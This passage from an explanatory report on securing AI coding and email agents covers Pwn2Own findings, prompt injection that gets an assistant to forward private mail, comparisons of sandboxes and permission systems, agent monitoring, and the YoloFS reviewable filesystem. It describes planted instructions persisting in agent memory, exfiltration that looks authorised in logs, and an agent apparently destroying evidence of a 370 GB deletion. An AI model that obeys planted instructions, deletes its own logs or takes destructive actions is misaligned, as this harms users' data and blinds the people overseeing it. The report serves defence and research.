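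Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) described the causes in general terms while the technical details were still confidential. The flaws came partly from common developer tools, whose powerful features, added over the years, are now a liability when an agent uses them. Agents also ask users to accept risks that the users may not be able to judge, and then trust their answers too much. The second cause fits the evidence on approval prompts, and a stronger sandbox wouldn't fix it if the user can still approve an exception. The Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026 New Targets and Categories* (2026) includes coding agents again.

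Both the contest and the vendors' rules leave out much of what could go wrong with email. OpenClaw's developers usually take no action on reports of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a permission rule, a login, a sandbox or another documented boundary. They might not act on a report of a hostile message that gets an assistant to forward private mail with a sending tool it is allowed to use. This sensibly separates software bugs from the known weaknesses of models, but the user's mail would be exposed either way.

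### Why research results are hard to compare

Rashidi searched the survey's 39 papers for comparisons between tighter sandboxes and more detailed permissions. Five of the papers propose ways to isolate agents and six propose permission systems, but none of the 11 tests its system against one of the other kind on a shared benchmark. Someone choosing between the two approaches therefore can't tell which would stop more of the same attacks, or how much they would gain from using both.

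Rashidi adds that the isolation and permission papers test their defences against attacks their own authors built. This seems slightly overstated, because Meng and colleagues took the attack goals for CELLMATE, their browser sandbox, from a public benchmark, though they still wrote the scripts that carried out the attacks. The general concern is a good one, because researchers who design both a defence and its test may overlook the same weakness in each. The study that found most published command denylists to be fragile started with lists that people had actually written. Rashidi suggests reusing its collection of bypasses to test newer permission systems.

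Comparisons are lacking because a fair benchmark is hard to build. A sandbox for web requests and a permission system for files protect different things, so the benchmark would need tasks that involve both. It would also have to measure how much useful work each system blocks, since a system that blocks everything would stop every attack. Rashidi names two existing benchmarks as the closest candidates. One tests whether models can escape from containers with known weaknesses, and the other whether agents will run risky code. Neither would show whether an email assistant can send a message to the wrong person.

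All the enforcement systems in the survey also assume that the rules are written correctly. On a personal computer, the user or a model will often write them, and both make mistakes. A published success rate therefore describes how well a system enforces good rules, but a home user also needs to know what happens when the rules are mediocre. Only testing the finished set-up with the user's own rules checks both the rules and their enforcement.

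### Monitoring the agent

Monitoring means recording what an agent does so a person or program can notice problems the limits missed. It can't prevent the first harmful action, but it can shorten the time before somebody stops the agent. It also provides the evidence needed to undo the damage.

Anthropic explains that if hostile text causes an agent to steal data with a tool it is allowed to use, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect a tool's results before the model reads them, although this adds delay and isn't a perfect defence. Misuse of an email assistant is a little easier to detect than Anthropic suggests, because the sent folder shows every recipient and the user can notice an unfamiliar address even if the software authorised the message.

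OpenClaw logs complete conversations to the user's disk, where any program with access to the user's files can read them. A log of an email assistant's work may contain much of the mailbox, so the agent's other tools shouldn't have access to it. An agent that can change or delete its log can also destroy evidence of what it did, as apparently happened to the Codex user who lost 370 GB of files. It is safer to keep a copy somewhere the agent can't write.

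Virtual machines make monitoring harder. Security software normally watches programs through the host's operating system, which can report when a program starts, opens a file or makes a connection. Inside a virtual machine, a separate kernel handles these actions, so the host's security software sees only the hypervisor, a single process whose contents it can't inspect. A company could put a monitor inside the virtual machine, but code that took control of the virtual machine might disable it. Event logs collected afterwards, as with Cowork, may arrive too late to stop the damage.

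Cohen and colleagues argue that watching the agent's process isn't enough, even when security software can see it, because a trusted program outside the sandbox may do the harm. They recommend recording what the agent wrote, which outside program read it, and whether that program then ran anything. Their company's product does this.

Another approach is to learn what normal work looks like and flag departures from it. Agent-Sentry, a system in Rashidi's survey, compares an agent's sequence of actions with past runs, checks sensitive values with fixed rules and sends doubtful cases to a language model. It stopped 94.3% of otherwise successful prompt injections in two benchmarks and let 95.1% of harmless runs through. At that rate, if an email assistant did 100 harmless jobs a day, Agent-Sentry would interrupt about five of them. That might be acceptable in an office with security staff, but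 many home users would probably turn Agent-Sentry off.

A simpler option for a home user is to look through the sent folder, the trash and the assistant's drafts once a day. This takes a few minutes and covers most of the mistakes an email assistant is likely to make. The trash is especially worth checking because providers usually empty it after a while.

### Holding file changes for review

With approval prompts, the user has to judge an action before seeing its effects. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a *filesystem* (the part of an operating system that stores and finds files), to let the user judge most changes afterwards. It keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them.

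Suppose an agent runs a script that rewrites one file and deletes another. YoloFS puts the rewritten version in a separate store and marks the second file as absent. The agent then sees the folder as if both changes had happened, but the originals are still on the disk. At the end of the session, the user sees a list of the files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted. The user can accept the changes, discard them or leave them for later, but the agent can't accept its own changes.

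YoloFS also takes a *snapshot*, a record of the files' state, after each command and shows the agent what the command changed. An agent that notices an unexpected deletion can return to the previous snapshot and try another method. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can still review them and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

Undo doesn't protect secrets, because it can't make an agent forget a password it has read. YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent opens a file the user wants to protect. The user can give a file or folder one of five rules: always allow, allow reading but ask before changes, allow only reading, always ask, or always refuse. A folder's rule covers everything inside it unless a more specific rule applies. If the user doesn't answer a request in time, YoloFS refuses it.

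YoloFS's requests name a file instead of a command. If a project's build script tries to read the user's login key, the user sees a request to open the key, which is much easier to judge than a routine-looking build command. The user's answer also applies no matter how the agent tries to open the file, so YoloFS avoids the main weakness of command filters.

Existing tools can undo only some of the damage an agent causes. Git doesn't cover files outside the project, and the agent can delete the project's saved history. Some filesystems can restore a whole disk to an earlier state, but this may also discard work the user has done since.

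### How well YoloFS worked

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 small projects. In each, a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, the original files were safe in all 11. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it, although nobody had told it to look for destructive changes.

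In the other three, the agent saw the changes and thought they were part of the job. One script copied a program's source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent took to be normal. YoloFS still held these changes for the user to reject, but no real users took part, so the test doesn't show whether users would have noticed them. A tired user reviewing hundreds of changes may accept them all, much as people do with approval prompts.

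The sample of 11 projects is also small. Even if they were chosen at random from such problems, eight successes out of 11 means the true rate of self-correction could be anywhere from about 39% to 94%. Zhong and colleagues kept each project to between 10 and 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easier to spot. An agent working in a large project might miss a single deleted file among thousands of legitimate changes.

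A second test measured interruptions in 112 routine tasks, each with a single operation such as copying or deleting a file.

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's interruptions without reducing the number of tasks it completed. It prompted the user only about files outside the project. Codex did equally well on both measures, so the advantage of YoloFS over Codex is that users can review and undo changes. The test program approved every request and chose "don't ask again" whenever it could, so the figures measure how often each product asked for permission, not whether a person would have answered sensibly.

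In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS was about as fast as an ordinary filesystem, except that accepting more than 100,000 changed files took an extra 3.5 seconds. The main obstacle for home users is that YoloFS runs only on Linux. On a Mac or Windows computer, they can get part of the benefit by giving the agent a copy of a folder and comparing it with the original before replacing anything. This is clumsier than using YoloFS and doesn't protect secrets elsewhere on the disk, but it would have saved the Davidovs a lot of worry about their photos.

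### What undo can't reverse

YoloFS covers only files, so it can't undo a booking, a sent message or a change to an online database. Zhong and colleagues suggest applying the same principles to other systems by showing what the agent did, making changes reversible where possible, and asking the user before making changes that can't be reversed.

In email, the user can already review an agent's drafts before sending them and easily reverse archiving. A mail tool could make deletion reversible too by moving messages to a review folder that only the user can empty. The tool would have to enforce this itself, since the usual account permissions for moving mail also allow deletion.

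If the agent has sent a message it shouldn't have, the best remedy is often a second message correcting the first. If it has leaked a password, the user has to change it, and should do so from a device the agent can't control. If it has leaked an access token, the user can cancel the token with the provider. These steps limit further harm, but they don't recover anything a thief has already copied.

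The agent may also need cleaning up. Anthropic warns that planted instructions can end up in an agent's saved memory, rules files or workspace, and the harness reloads them each time the agent starts. A user who restores the deleted mail but keeps the same memory may see the problem return. It is safer to restore those files to their state before the incident or start with empty ones, and then rerun the test before reconnecting the real mailbox.
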